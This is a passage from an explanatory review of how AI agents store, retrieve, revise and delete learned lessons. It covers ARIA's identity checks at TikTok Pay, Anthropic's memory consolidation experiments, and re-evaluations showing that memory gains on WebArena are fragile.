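If the expense agent writes a note after every restaurant bill, it may soon have a dozen versions of the guest rule. A search for the four closest entries could then return four versions of that rule and leave out the one about itemized receipts. A merging pass combines entries with similar embeddings. It has to keep the conditions on each rule, or it could merge the rule for client dinners with the one for solo dinners.

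A dozen notes can also be weaker evidence than they appear. If the agent wrote eleven of them after reading the first, all twelve may rest on a single observation. The merged entry should therefore record how many separate outcomes support it, not how many notes.

The index determines what the search compares with the new task. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the records agent compared the wording of questions, while the driving agent compared the car's state, goal and recent path. The expense agent could index the guest rule under "restaurant", "catering" and "takeaway" as well as "hospitality", which would make the rule easier to find when a receipt shows six pizzas.

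Retrieving several entries gives an agent a chance to notice conflicts between them, but it also adds text and brings in less similar cases. The driving agent read only one entry per task, so when that entry was wrong, the agent had no other example to compare it with.

### Revising one lesson without losing the others

When an agent keeps all its lessons in a single document, the model may rewrite the existing lessons each time it adds one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded a severe case of what they call context collapse on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model since superseded. At step 60, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

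Their remedy is to divide the document into separate items, each with its own identifier. A model proposes a few changes, and ordinary code inserts them without touching the other items. Each item also has counters for how often it helped and did harm. A bad update can still spoil an item, but it can't erase the whole document.

### Deciding what to delete

Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for deleting entries. The first deleted any entry that the agent had retrieved no more than α times in a recent period. This rule also limits the size of the store. Suppose α is 4 and the agent handles 500 tasks in that period, reading four entries for each. It makes 2,000 retrievals, so at most 400 entries can have been retrieved five or more times.

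The second ground was poor results. An entry had to go once the agent had retrieved it more than *n* times and

(1/*f*) Σⱼ Φⱼ ≤ β

Here *f* is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, Φⱼ is the score of the *j*-th task for which it did so, and β is a threshold. The minimum *n* protects an entry from deletion after one or two bad results.

The next table shows the success rate, with the number of entries left at the end in brackets. The strict check determined which entries were admitted and how each task was rated.

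| Ground for deletion | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Disuse | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both rules together | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Xiong and colleagues multiply the two tests in the formula for the last row, so the formula would delete an entry only if it failed both. But the combined rule left fewer entries than either rule alone, so failing one test was evidently enough for an entry to be deleted.

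Deleting entries with poor results raised the success rate in all three tests. Many of these entries had looked relevant to the new task, but the agent's output did not resemble the stored output, so they had given it little guidance. Deleting unused entries made the store smaller but changed little else. Even when limited to 100 entries, the records agent did better than with its original 100 examples.

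When a language model did the scoring, deleting by results lowered success from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks, and raised it slightly on patient records. This deletion rule also rates an entry by the agent's results on the tasks where it used that entry, so a useful entry that comes up mainly in hard tasks will get a low rating. Deletion for disuse can remove lessons that the agent needs only rarely. For example, the expense agent might use its rule for the annual conference every November and lose it each spring.

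### Lessons that were once correct

A stored lesson can also become wrong because the world changes. If a finance department reverses a rule, for example, a lesson that has worked a hundred times becomes wrong. Xiong and colleagues rearranged their tasks so that one type followed another, and the agents coped fairly well, but the correct answer to an old task never changed, so the experiment didn't test this problem.

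*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a result from TEPA, a 2026 study of memory after such changes. An agent with append-only memory, which adds entries but never revises or removes any, scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. These figures are second-hand and may not be exact, but an example shows how a memory could do worse than none. Suppose the expense agent has 40 equally similar dinner claims on file and only one is from after the rule change. If it retrieves five at random, it has a one-in-eight chance of seeing the new one, and even then the other four follow the old rule. Without a memory, it would at least read the current form with no outdated examples to copy.

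Deleting unused entries wouldn't remove those claims, because the agent keeps retrieving them. Deleting entries with poor results would eventually remove them, but slowly if they had a long record of success. After 100 successes, an entry needs 100 failures before its average falls to 0.5. An average over the last ten uses would fall that far after five failures, but bad luck would also affect it more.

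It is usually better to replace the old rule directly as soon as the agent has good evidence of the change. The new entry needs a start date because a September dinner that an employee claims in October may still fall under the old rule. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents. The survey found that researchers had worked more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

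### Four layers of memory

Published on 6 November 2026, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers most of these operations in one system. Anthropic ran the tests itself, on its own models. Its definition of memory leaves out changes to a model's weights, learning within one conversation, and the summaries that let a long session continue. 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, lists the four layers that remain:

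1. Transcripts are the full trajectories of past sessions, including the user's requests.
2. Memory notes contain observations, rules and plans that the agent considered worth keeping.
3. Memory representations organize this material, for example as a wiki with linked pages on each topic.
4. Injected context is a short text that the system loads at the start of every session.

An agent has to open or search the first three layers, but it gets the injected context even if it doesn't know there is anything to look for. A mistake in the injected context therefore reaches every session. The text has to be short because it takes up room in the context window and models follow long instruction files less reliably. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its automatic memory.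 This part serves as an index to the other files.

### What the models chose to write

In one test, from Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it received the correct one and could write a note. Every question started a fresh session, so only the notes carried over. 박정환 gives these average scores for the two newest models in the test:

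| Model | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |

The older Opus 5 scored lower than the other two without memory (0.564) but about the same with it, so it gained more. The test gives an agent unusually good feedback, since few employers supply the right answer after every task. Opus 5's notes also contained answers to earlier questions as well as general rules, so some of its gain may have come from looking up those answers.

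The models differed in how thoroughly they checked their ideas before storing them. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections for the others. Opus 5 was the first to turn most failures into a tested rule and to note how it had verified the rule.

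Older models also needed more instruction. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering. When Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its guesses, its score almost doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without such a prompt. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to be told that a memory folder existed. An instruction to record only failures removed most of the benefit of memory for both models. A successful query can show which table holds the data, but under that instruction the model would not have written this down.

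The video game *Pokémon Red* gave the models more freedom in what to store. The player explores a map and earns badges by winning certain battles. Qubit, in *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), compares two models after about 10,000 steps:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | Almost 1 million | About 43,000 |
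| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often created a separate file for a battle, an item or a character, and many of these soon went out of date. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out what the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept routes, plans and rules it had worked out.

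The comparison can't show how much the notes contributed. It consists of one run per model, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Fable 5 (June 2026) is also more than a year newer than Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) and would probably have played better even with the same notes. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by giving each model the other's notes.

Some of Fable 5's rules may also be wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing whenever more than three attempts fail. But catching is partly random in this game, so the next attempt might have worked without the change. The rule could be based on luck, like the lessons that Nakayashiki's models wrote after a chance failure.

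### "Dreaming": checking notes against transcripts

Consolidation is a separate pass that checks, merges, rewrites or deletes stored lessons. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming". Between sessions, when the agent has no task, a model reads old transcripts and edits files. This is similar to "sleep-time compute", a term from researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, for using idle time to reorganize what a model will need later.

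A wrong note in *Pokémon Red* shows how this can help. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A one-way ledge near the western entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark but wrote down that it was on the east side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that the mountain was behind it, walked the wrong way and fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so it attributed the fall to walking too far west.

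With the wrong note, Claude fell three times, returned to the previous city and never reached Cerulean City on the other side of the mountain. Anthropic then ran a consolidation pass on the same folder, in which Claude compared its notes with the transcript and corrected the location. In a run with the corrected note, Claude went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps, according to Qubit.

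This is a stronger comparison than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because it starts from the same folder and changes the notes. It is still a single example, and Anthropic chose to test consolidation where it already knew there was an error. The correction also depended on the transcript, which had enough information to place the building correctly. With only the notes, Claude would have had nothing to check them against.

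An agent can use a transcript to check whether it misread what happened, but the transcript contains no evidence of later changes. If the expense agent's records all end in September, a consolidation pass in October will confirm that dinners need no guest names, even if the rule has changed since. To find out, the agent would have to look at the finance department's current rules or ask the clerk again.

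### Building a wiki from documents

Anthropic also used consolidation to build a wiki from documents that nobody had organized for the agent. The documents were about 350,000 files (420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Each session built on the previous one, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

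Claude then answered 25 questions about the company. The scores are the percentage of grading criteria that the answers met.

| What Claude could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search in the original files | 53% |
| Search and the wiki | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did slightly worse than search alone, so it worked best as a guide to the files. Using the wiki and search together beat search alone by 8 percentage points, but 25 questions are too few for a precise estimate. It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Whether that offsets the tokens used to build the wiki depends on how often people use it. If each session had used a million tokens, building the wiki would have taken 128 million, which the saving would offset only after 6,400 questions.

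The wiki helped more when an answer required several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from more than one file, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search. On another legal task, where most answers were in a single file, the wiki had no clear advantage. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, so an agent would have had less to read if it had opened the originals.

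Several agents writing to the same wiki page caused a different problem. In a simulated company takeover, they entered contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's work. A legal brief based on the wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts (72%). Anthropic had Claude review the failures and revise the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote each contract's page and copied the terms word for word. 机器之心 reports that coverage then rose. Copying the exact terms makes a page longer, but it avoids leaving out a word that could reverse a term's meaning.

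Techzine reports in *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* that developers can choose how often consolidation runs. Each pass takes computing power, so reviewing every note each night would be wasteful. Anthropic recommends more frequent checks for notes that go out of date easily and for those that the agent uses often. The rule for asking a person, *npL* > *c*, leads to the same recommendation if *p* is the chance that the note is wrong and *n* is the number of times the agent will use it before the next check. For example, if the expense agent uses the guest rule 200 times a month, each error takes 50 minutes to fix and a check takes 3 minutes of someone's time, a monthly check saves time on average even if the chance that the rule has changed is 1 in 3,000.

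## A complete system: ARIA and identity checks at TikTok Pay

ARIA (Adaptive Reflective Interactive Agent) combines most of the parts described so far. It estimates its own confidence, asks experts when unsure, stores what they tell it and retires older rules that their answers contradict. In July 2025, He and colleagues first described ARIA, which they tested at TikTok Pay, the payment service of the video app TikTok.

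The task is part of customer due diligence, the checks that financial companies make on new customers. When someone applies for an account, a search system looks for similar people on risk lists, such as sanctions lists. ARIA then decides whether the applicant is the person on the list. If it decides they match, the applicant usually can't open an account. The decision is difficult because names have several spellings, lists often lack details such as a full date of birth, and the rules for what counts as a match change.

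### One case from application to stored rule

He and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented applicant, Siti Aishah binti Hamid, a Malaysian born on 12 May 1985. The list contains Aishah Hamid, also known as Siti Hamid, a Malaysian born in May 1985. She is listed as a level 3 "politically exposed person", someone whose public position raises the risk of corruption.

1. **First judgement.** ARIA searches its knowledge store and calls the pair a potential match, because the names overlap and the nationality, month and year agree.
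2. **Reflective questions.** The model answers a fixed set of questions about its evidence, its assumptions, its knowledge of the relevant rules and its decisions in similar cases. It notes that it has assumed the missing day of birth doesn't matter, and that it knows of no clear rule on this for level 3.
3. **Confidence rating.** Based on these answers, the model rates its confidence as High, Moderate or Low. Here it chooses Moderate.
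4. **Question to an expert.** At High, ARIA would have decided alone. At Moderate or Low, it asks an expert if any of its query budget remains. It asks whether this is a match and what the policy is on a missing day of birth. The expert also sees the model's answers from step 2.
5. **Extraction.** The expert replies that this is a match, and that at level 3 the month and year are enough if the other details agree strongly. ARIA stores two entries, the case with its correct answer and the general rule. Each has an identifier, a date, a source and the status "valid".
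6. **Comparison.** ARIA retrieves older entries with similar content, and a model judges how each one relates to the new rule. One entry, from January 2024, requires an exact date of birth at level 3. ARIA marks it as superseded and links it to the new rule.

The old rule was already in the store, with the status "valid", when the model reported no clear rule in step 2. If the first search had found it, ARIA might have rejected the match with High confidence without asking anyone.

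ARIA can also mark a rule as potentially outdated when a new one casts doubt on it without clearly replacing it. In another invented case, an expert accepts a year of birth alone for people on a terrorism-financing list, while an older rule requires more for every sanctions list. The older rule may still be right for the other lists, but a single status applies to the whole rule. Marking it as superseded would remove it for every list, so splitting it into two rules would be better.

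If ARIA can't tell how two rules relate, it can ask the expert another question. For example, an expert may allow small spelling differences in common Chinese names, such as Zhang and Zang, when the date of birth matches exactly. ARIA then asks whether the older rule requiring exact spelling still applies to other names.

### How ARIA ranks its rules

When a new case arrives, ARIA gives each stored entry a score:

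score = *W* × exp(−λ × age) × relevance

*W* is 1 if the entry's status is valid, 0 if it is superseded and a number the designer chooses if it is potentially outdated. Age is the time since a person last confirmed or updated the entry, or since its status last changed. λ determines how fast an entry loses weight, and relevance measures how closely it fits the case.

Suppose λ is 0.01 per day, so that a score halves about every 69 days. A valid rule with a relevance of 0.95 that an expert last confirmed 200 days ago scores

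1 × exp(−0.01 × 200) × 0.95 = 0.13

A less relevant rule (0.7) that an expert confirmed 10 days ago scores

1 × exp(−0.01 × 10) × 0.7 = 0.63

The second rule ranks far higher even though the first fits the case better and may still be correct. The order doesn't change over time, because both scores shrink at the same rate. For the older rule to compete with the newer one, someone would have to reconfirm it about every 40 days. With 200 such rules, that would take five questions a day. Using a smaller λ for rules that seldom change would avoid most of these questions.

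The definition of age also means that marking a rule as potentially outdated can raise its score and give it more weight. When ARIA marks the 200-day-old rule this way, the status change resets its age to zero. If *W* is then 0.5, the score rises from 0.13 to 0.475. Keeping separate dates for confirmations and status changes would fix this.

### Results on 11,846 cases

The researchers ran ARIA on 11,846 real cases in the order they arrived. Only 156 were true matches. The researchers report sensitivity, the share of true matches an agent finds, and specificity, the share of non-matches it correctly clears. The table gives the corresponding counts. All the agents used GPT-4o, and the last four in the table could ask experts 1,000 questions or had an equivalent amount of expert knowledge.

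| Agent | Matches found, of 156 | False alarms, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| Static agent, no learning | 110 | 4,046 |
| Reflexion, no expert | 120 | 3,622 |
| Expert knowledge loaded in advance, then fixed | 130 | 2,967 |
| Questions about random cases | 134 | 2,727 |
| Questions when confidence is low | 136 | 2,510 |
| ARIA | 139 | 2,308 |

ARIA had the best result in both columns. But only about one in 18 of the applicants it flagged was really on a list, so a person would have to review the flags before the company turned anyone away. ARIA also missed 17 true matches.

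In the table, Reflexion did better than the static agent but worse than every agent with expert help. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-AI Interaction* similarly reports that agents that only reflect on past attempts stop improving without new outside signals. The paper's system lets a person send messages and edit the agent's plan, its output files and the criteria for judging them. A person can therefore correct a mistake the agent hasn't noticed, whereas ARIA's questions don't allow this when its confidence is High.

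ARIA's lead of three matches over the simpler method, which asks when confidence is low, could easily be chance. Suppose ARIA found all 136 of the simpler method's matches and three more. If the two methods were equally good, all three differing cases would still favour the same method a quarter of the time. The difference of 202 false alarms is less likely to be chance, and ARIA was also ahead on both measures with 50, 100 and 500 questions. But He and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A rule that ARIA happens to learn early can change its decisions in many later cases, so results might vary more between runs than they would if the cases were independent.

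The static agent also had no reflective questions, so the gap of 29 matches between it and ARIA does not measure learning alone. The results don't include a no-memory baseline, which would be ARIA with its store emptied after every case.

With ARIA and 1,000 questions to experts, the small Qwen2.5-7B improved from 101 matches to 131, and its false alarms fell from 4,531 to 2,578. It did better with this help than GPT-4o did alone. GPT-4o is out of date, and a current model might find more matches without help. But no model can learn a company's unpublished rules from public text, so stronger models should still get some benefit from asking.

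### Which parts of ARIA helped

He and colleagues also removed one part of ARIA at a time, with GPT-4o and a budget of 100 questions.

| Version | Matches found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ARIA | 130 | 3,013 |
| Experts give only labels | 124 | 3,345 |
| No resolution of conflicts between rules | 125 | 3,357 |
| No reflective questions | 127 | 3,134 |
| No preference for recently confirmed rules | 130 | 3,108 |

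Explanations and conflict resolution made the largest difference. With labels alone, ARIA did slightly worse than the simpler method, which asks when confidence is low. That method found 125 matches with 3,252 false alarms. ARIA's advantage therefore seems to come more from what it learns from each answer than from choosing better cases to ask about.

That advantage may take more of the expert's time than the budget shows. The researchers say every type of question can count as one unit for simplicity, so an agent that asks for explanations may get more of the expert's time for the same budget than one that asks for labels.

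Giving more weight to recently confirmed rules produced no additional matches but avoided 95 false alarms. This is weak support for the ranking formula, though few rules may have changed during the period. The researchers say only that rules and lists may have changed, so the test can't show how quickly ARIA responds to a change.

### The contract test

The second test used CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which lawyers have labelled important clauses. The agents had to sort 13,101 clauses into 41 types, such as confidentiality or governing law. A strong language model played the expert, but the correct clause type always came from CUAD's labels.

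GPT-4o alone sorted 48.7% of the clauses correctly, and Reflexion sorted 50.0%. With a budget of 2,000 units, the agent with expert knowledge loaded in advance reached 57.4%, the agent that asked questions when its confidence was low reached 57.9%, and ARIA reached 63.6%. ARIA's lead over the next best agent was about 745 clauses, which is much more convincing than a lead of three matches. A label used 1 unit of the budget, an explanation 2 and a summary of rules 3, so the budget partly reflected the extra work of giving a longer answer.

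As the task went on, the researchers also changed how often each type of clause appeared, reworded some clauses and gave the simulated expert new legal interpretations. In one example, the expert first treats a contract's choice of law as absolute and later allows more exceptions. But the score counts only the clause type, which is still "governing law" after such a change, so an agent could keep the outdated interpretation and lose no points.

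### Do the expert's answers count in the score?

If ARIA misjudges a case and the expert then corrects it, it matters whether that case still counts as an error, because correcting the current case is not learning.

The ARIA paper is unclear about whether its scores count the expert's corrections. Its formula scores the prediction ARIA makes before asking the expert, but its worked examples end with a final output that follows the expert's reply. In the identity checks, ARIA with 1,000 questions made 668 fewer errors than the agent with expert knowledge loaded in advance. If the expert's corrections counted, they could account for that whole difference.

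The contract results suggest that the labels an agent asked for did not count toward its score, at least in that test. One agent asked about random clauses. GPT-4o alone got 51% of the clauses wrong, so 2,000 random labels would have corrected about 1,026 errors even if the agent had learned nothing. But the agent got only 812 more clauses right than GPT-4o alone. The score must therefore have been based on the agent's first predictions, unless the agent used its budget for something other than labels or the labels made it worse on other clauses.

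The same uncertainty affects the results with larger budgets in the identity checks:

| Questions allowed | Matches found | False alarms | False alarms avoided per extra question | Average minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 3,330 | | 0.13 |
| 100 | 130 | 3,013 | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 135 | 2,560 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 2,308 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| No limit (3,121 asked) | 147 | 1,386 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

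The early questions helped far more than the later ones, as expected if the first answers supplied rules that applied to many cases. Beyond 500 questions, each additional question avoided about half a false alarm. If direct corrections counted toward the results, they alone could explain that rate.

With no limit on questions, ARIA asked about at most 3,121 cases (26%) and decided at least 8,725 with High confidence. It still made 1,395 errors. If the scoring included expert corrections, ARIA made all of these errors with High confidence, and at least nine true matches went through without a question. Otherwise, experts later corrected some of the wrong first judgements counted as errors, so the decisions the company would have acted on were more accurate than the results in the table.

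The unlimited run also shows a weakness in how ARIA uses a smaller budget. ARIA asks whenever its confidence is below High, and never saves questions for later. If the doubtful cases were spread evenly, a budget of 1,000 questions would run out about a third of the way through the test, and a budget of 100 after about 3%. ARIA then couldn't ask the expert about rules that changed later. The cost rule for asking would at least hold back questions whose answers are unlikely to be worth the expert's time.

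### How much time ARIA saves

Before ARIA, experts reviewed every case, which took about 12 minutes each, or roughly 2,370 hours for all 11,846 cases. ARIA averages 0.23 minutes per case when it asks experts 1,000 questions, so it would need 45 hours, but it's unclear whether this includes the time experts spend answering.

Raising the number of questions from 50 to 1,000 adds about 75 seconds per extra question. An expert could give a short reply in that time, but it could also be the time the model takes to extract and compare rules. He and colleagues say answering ARIA's questions is much quicker than reviewing a case from scratch, but they give no figure. Even if each answer took 12 minutes, 1,000 answers would add only about one minute to the average case.

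Reviewing the false alarms would probably take longer. If an expert spent 12 minutes on each of the 2,447 applicants ARIA flagged, the reviews would take 489 hours. The saving would then be about 77% instead of 98%, and ARIA would still miss 17 true matches.

### Expert mistakes and the deployment claim

Human experts get a perfect score on both measures in the comparison, which would happen if their decisions were used as the correct answers. He and colleagues acknowledge that ARIA depends on accurate and responsive experts. If an expert misremembers a policy, ARIA can store the mistake as a valid rule and mark the correct rule as superseded, which reduces the correct rule's score to zero. As with the finance clerks, a second opinion would probably be worth getting before ARIA replaces a rule that affects hundreds of applicants.

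The researchers also report that TikTok Pay uses ARIA and has more than 150 million monthly users. Those are users of the payment service, so the number doesn't show how many identity checks ARIA handles. According to The Business Times' *TikTok explores feature to send money over direct messages* (2026), the service is available only in Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand, where people use it to pay in TikTok's shop. Those countries have about 200 million people in total, so the figure would mean roughly three in four residents use the service every month. The researchers may have counted differently, or the service may have covered other countries when they wrote.

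Six of the paper's eleven authors worked at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The code and the contracts are public, but the identity checks use real customers' data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the main test. The paper also gives no error rates from live use. To judge the deployed system, readers would need to know how many applicants ARIA turns away without human review, and how many of those applicants were not the person on the list.

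## How much agents improve, and how reliably

ARIA was not compared with a version without memory, so it is unclear how much of its score came from learning. Other studies make this comparison but run each agent only once, on tasks in a fixed order. When researchers at Salesforce repeated two of those tests more carefully, most of the reported gain disappeared.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose the expense agent gets 70% of its claims right in September and 80% in October. It may have learned something, or October's claims may have been easier. Running the agent without memory on the same claims would distinguish between the two explanations.

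Chance can still produce a difference in results. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. In a learning agent, early luck can also change a stored lesson, which then affects results on later tasks. Researchers therefore need several complete runs, each starting with an empty store of lessons. They also need to vary the task order, because tasks in real use don't arrive easiest first.

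A test should include both repeated and unseen tasks. An agent that remembers how to file a hotel bill will file the next one faster, but may be no better at filing a kind of expense it has never seen. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between checks of what an agent can retrieve and evidence that it has learned.

Learning also uses tokens, and *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) argues that tests of web agents must count those used to read from memory. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 tokens at each step, and a memory cuts the average task from 8.8 steps to 7.4. The memory reduces total token use only if the agent reads fewer than about 950 tokens of lessons per step, and the limit is lower once the tokens used to write the lessons are counted.

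### The first gains on WebArena

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, a GPT-4 agent that stored workflows completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks. The best earlier agent without hand-written workflows completed 23.5%, but it read the web pages in a different format. When it used the same format as the workflow agent, it completed 15.0%, so the gain in that format was 20.5 points.

Some of that gain probably came from tasks that nearly repeated earlier ones, since WebArena builds several tasks from each template. On a subset with one task per template, the agent still completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for the baseline, even though it had fewer earlier tasks to learn from.

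The gain was much smaller with a stronger model. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 32.7% of the tasks without memory and 36.3% with Agent Workflow Memory. It completed 40.4% when it stored its skills as short programs instead.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported larger gains for their own method, which also learns from failures. They tested it on 684 tasks, leaving out those on the map website because of technical problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with three outdated models.

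| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Agent Workflow Memory gave little or no benefit to the two models with stronger baselines. ReasoningBank helped all three models, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it also reduced the average number of steps from 8.8 to 7.4.

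### Salesforce's re-evaluation

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested both methods at Salesforce in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They used all 812 WebArena tasks, 910 from VisualWebArena (where agents also have to understand images) and 267 from SCUBA (which covers work in customer management software). Most of their tests used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, in an improved agent program, and they ran every condition three times. They also told the model that wrote the lessons whether each attempt had actually succeeded. This was better feedback than the methods had in the original tests, which relied on a model's verdicts.

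| Percentage of tasks completed | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.9 | 29.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 54.5 | 28.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 55.6 | 31.1 |

Without any memory, the new agent did about as well on WebArena as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done with ReasoningBank. With ReasoningBank, the new agent scored only 1.5 points higher (p = 0.23), meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 23% of the time if the method had no effect. After three more runs of each condition, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07, so a small benefit is plausible but not established.

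The effect also differed between websites, which the average doesn't show. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank raised success on shopping tasks from 45.8% to 52.8% but lowered it on map tasks from 53.2% to 48.6%. On SCUBA, Synapse, an older method that stores whole trajectories, scored 33.2%, higher than both newer methods.

A stronger model only partly explains the smaller gain. Ye and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ReasoningBank raised its score from 49.0% to 51.0%. Without the map tasks, which the original study left out, the scores work out at 51.4% and 53.2%. Ouyang and colleagues reported a similar score with ReasoningBank, 53.9%, but a much lower baseline, 46.7%. Although the two sets of tasks differ slightly, the comparison suggests that a better agent program can provide much of the benefit that seemed to come from memory.

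Results also varied between runs. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across 12 groups of tasks and two memory methods, memory increased the standard deviation in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread and both methods share the same baseline runs.

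Results with other models make it less certain that memory generally increases variance. Across six groups of WebArena tasks, each run in two task orders, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 8 of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, 7 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But runs differed by as much as 13.2 points in one group with GPT-OSS-120B, so a single run can be misleading whether or not memory is the cause.

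### The hidden order of the tasks

Earlier tests presented the WebArena tasks in order of ID number. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of an agent without memory along that order and found that the easier tasks tended to come first. In two of the three sequences, the success rate started at about 75% and later fell below 40%. The benchmark's developers may have written the easy tasks first.

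The researchers then shuffled the tasks in two ways. The next table gives the percentage completed with GPT-5-mini.

| Benchmark and method | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

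On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory before shuffling, but an average of 4.5 points below it after shuffling. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better after shuffling. With the first shuffle, ReasoningBank also scored below the agent without memory when using GPT-OSS-120B (37.0% compared with 40.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (48.0% compared with 49.0%).

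Easy tasks may help at the start because they give the agent correct procedures to store before it faces harder ones. Alternatively, the order may have affected the websites, since agents can leave behind changes such as a new forum post. The study compares all three orders with a single no-memory score. Running the agent without memory in each shuffled order would have shown whether such changes affected the results.

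### Plausible lessons that don't apply

Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons and found that many recommended calling an API, an interface through which one program sends commands to another. The agent could use only a browser, but the model that wrote the lessons had not been given this information. Other lessons recommended asking the user for confirmation. The agent couldn't do this either, and trying could leave it waiting until its time ran out.

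Ambiguous tasks produced irrelevant lessons. One task was to "show me something" for teeth grinding, which meant finding a mouth guard in the online shop. The agent gave health advice, failed, and stored a lesson about collecting a patient's details before answering medical questions. In another task, the checker rejected the correct answer "$0.00" because it was not written as "0". The agent's resulting lesson was to look for purchases under other accounts.

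A lucky success could also spread a bad method. When the map website failed to load a route, one agent calculated the straight-line distance from coordinates, multiplied it by 1.3 and estimated the driving time. Its answer, that the journey would take less than an hour, passed the check. The agent stored the method as a fallback, and in runs where this happened early, it used the method more often in later tasks.

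The researchers also gave the lesson-writing model the scoring criteria, a record of failed clicks and entries, and an instruction to avoid API calls and requests for confirmation. Together these raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in the first shuffle and 1.1 in the second, but both scores stayed below the baseline. The researchers report that the changes closed 31% of the loss. The rounded scores give about 33% if the loss is measured from ReasoningBank's result in the default order, and about 44% if measured from the agent without memory.

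The problem also appeared with another kind of memory. Ye and colleagues let agents write lessons, skills and instructions to a folder of files while working on simulated office tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 24.5% without memory and 22.3% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 30.5% without memory and 29.7% with it. These results don't rule out larger gains with better models or feedback. On CL-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.183 when it received the correct answer after every question.

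A complete WebArena run with GPT-5-mini cost only about $25, so cost alone need not prevent researchers from repeating such tests.

### Playing the same game again: EvoTest

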